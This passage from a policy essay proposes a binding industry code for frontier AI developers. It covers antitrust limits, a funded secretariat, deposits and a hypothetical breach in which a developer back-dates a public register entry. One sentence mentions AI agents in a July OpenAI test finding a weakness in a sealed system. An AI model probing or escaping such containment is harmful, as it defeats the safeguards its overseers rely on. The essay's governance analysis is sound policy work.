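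Current and former antitrust officials mostly think developers can cooperate on safety under existing law. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise sees more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. State attorneys general oppose exceptions for particular industries, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*.

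These opinions are reassuring about shared warnings but much less so about a coordinated slowdown. According to the Mondaq analysis, the government's 2014 policy on sharing cyber threat information does not necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown would need special protection.

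A code that, like the Principles, leaves each company to make its own decisions could probably include shared warnings, common tests and minimum conditions for access. It should leave out any promise to slow down together. Felstead prefers to handle slowdowns through a statute that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring.

### Outline of a better code

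| Fault in the Principles | Rule in the AI code |
|---|---|
| Conditions depended on the vendor's private judgment | Each condition names a document or test result that the developer must have before it acts |
| Conditions applied only before a sale | Conditions also apply to training, testing and internal use |
| Public reports left out company names | Each developer publishes a report under its own name twice a year, and the secretariat publishes its own findings |
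| The reviews ended when Carnegie withdrew | A permanent secretariat receives its funding three years in advance |
| A breach had no set consequence | Each developer pays a deposit, which it can lose |
| The code did not deal with companies that stayed out | The secretariat assesses them from public evidence and lets them join on the same terms |

Companies can publish reports under their own names without revealing secrets. Brookings explains that developers can describe their risk management under a voluntary AI code adopted by the G7 countries, using a common format that the OECD launched in February 2025. The developers write these reports themselves, so the secretariat would need inspectors to check them. The secretariat should also define in advance which incidents a developer must report, an idea Hatz found in research on aviation and nuclear power.

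INPO has 300 employees and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). A permanent secretariat overseeing six AI developers could be smaller. If it employed 60 people at an illustrative cost of $500,000 each, its budget would be $30 million a year, or $5 million per developer. Larger companies could pay more so that smaller ones could afford to join. If developers paid in advance, none could cut off funding as soon as it received a bad report.

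American courts generally refuse to enforce contract terms that merely punish, so the size of the deposit should reflect the likely cost of investigating and repairing a breach. Competitors should have no vote on whether a developer loses its deposit, partly because of antitrust law and partly because they would benefit from the loss.

Companies that stay out are the hardest problem. If the members agreed not to do business with them, that could be an unlawful boycott. The secretariat can instead publish what it knows about outsiders and let insurers, large customers and governments decide how to respond, much as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer does with INPO membership. New companies can also change their minds. Several reactor start-ups were balking at joining INPO in April 2026, as Camacho reported, but in July TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join, according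 to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). None of this would sway a developer whose customers, insurers and government didn't care whether it joined, and only a law could bind such a company.

### One clause from wording to breach

A clause on dangerous capabilities might read as follows:

> A developer will not let anyone, including its own staff, use a model without its safeguards against cyberattack until it has proof of the user's identity and a report less than 12 months old from an approved assessor. The report must confirm that the user works in a sealed system and keeps complete records. The developer will enter the dates of the report and of first use in a public register within two working days. If the report expires, the developer will end access within 24 hours.

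Suppose a security company called Pell applies to a developer called Arden on 1 March. Pell proves its identity, but the assessor cannot visit until 20 March. Arden expects to make $30 million from the contract and fears that Pell will go to a competitor if it has to wait.

If the clause used the language of the Principles, Arden could make "a reasonable judgment" that Pell would have its report "in a timely fashion", open access on 3 March and claim to have complied. Even if the assessor later found that Pell kept no records, Arden could still say that its judgment had been reasonable at the time.

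Under the wording above, Arden has to wait. Suppose it opens access on 3 March anyway but enters the opening date in the register as 23 March. The public sees nothing wrong, because that date falls after the assessor's report of 21 March. In April an inspector from the secretariat compares the register with Arden's server records and finds the earlier date. Nobody has to establish what Arden's managers believed about Pell. Arden has 14 days to reply. Three people with no ties to any developer then decide the case, publish their finding and take $60 million from Arden's deposit.

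Whether this would have deterred Arden depends on the inspections. With a 70 per cent chance of discovery, the expected loss is $42 million, which is more than Arden stood to gain. At 40 per cent it is $24 million, and a company that cared only about profit would take the risk. The clause would be of little use if the secretariat had to accept Arden's register without checking it.

The clause has limits even with good inspectors. The assessor could be careless, or Pell could show it forged records, as suppliers did in South Korea. Arden would then have complied with the clause and still given an unsafe customer access, and the secretariat could only remove the assessor from its list and end Pell's access. The words "including its own staff" would have extended the clause to a test like OpenAI's in July, so an assessor would have had to examine the sealed system first. No one can know whether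 the assessor would have found the weakness the agents found.

### Whether a code would delay legislation

A good code could still do harm if politicians used it as a reason not to legislate. The failed self-assessment programme for American investment banks is a warning of this risk. Vice President Vance has already said that the administration prefers cooperation with AI companies to regulation. In June, three years after the first White House commitments, Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to require developers to pause at dangerous thresholds. The commitments may have contributed little to this inaction, since Congress is slow on most subjects, but its members could cite them as a reason not to act.

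Regulators need tests, inspectors and definitions before they can enforce anything, and an industry code can produce these sooner than a legislature can. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues that self-regulation alone is probably insufficient for frontier models but may help build the infrastructure for formal regulation. California's law is some evidence of this, since it requires the kind of safety framework that companies had first promised in Seoul. The state might have required these frameworks anyway, but it could draw on documents that companies had already written.

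The Principles are weak evidence for either side. No government is known to have postponed a nuclear law because of them, and there is little sign that any government copied their conditions into one. Their vague wording may partly explain the lack of copying. A legislator would gain little from the phrase "a reasonable judgment", but could copy a rule that requires an assessor's report before access begins.

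The secretariat's staff and test methods could also pass to a government body. A proposal in Lawfare would build a federal supervisor for frontier AI around the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It concedes that the supervisor's attitude would follow the party in power unless agencies were truly independent. A code with its own funding could keep the inspections going if an administration lost interest, as happened with the 2023 commitments.

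Developers could reduce the danger of delay by agreeing that each clause will lapse in any country whose law requires at least as much. They could also promise not to cite the code when lobbying against such a law. Journalists could check whether companies keep that promise in public hearings, but not in private conversations with legislators.
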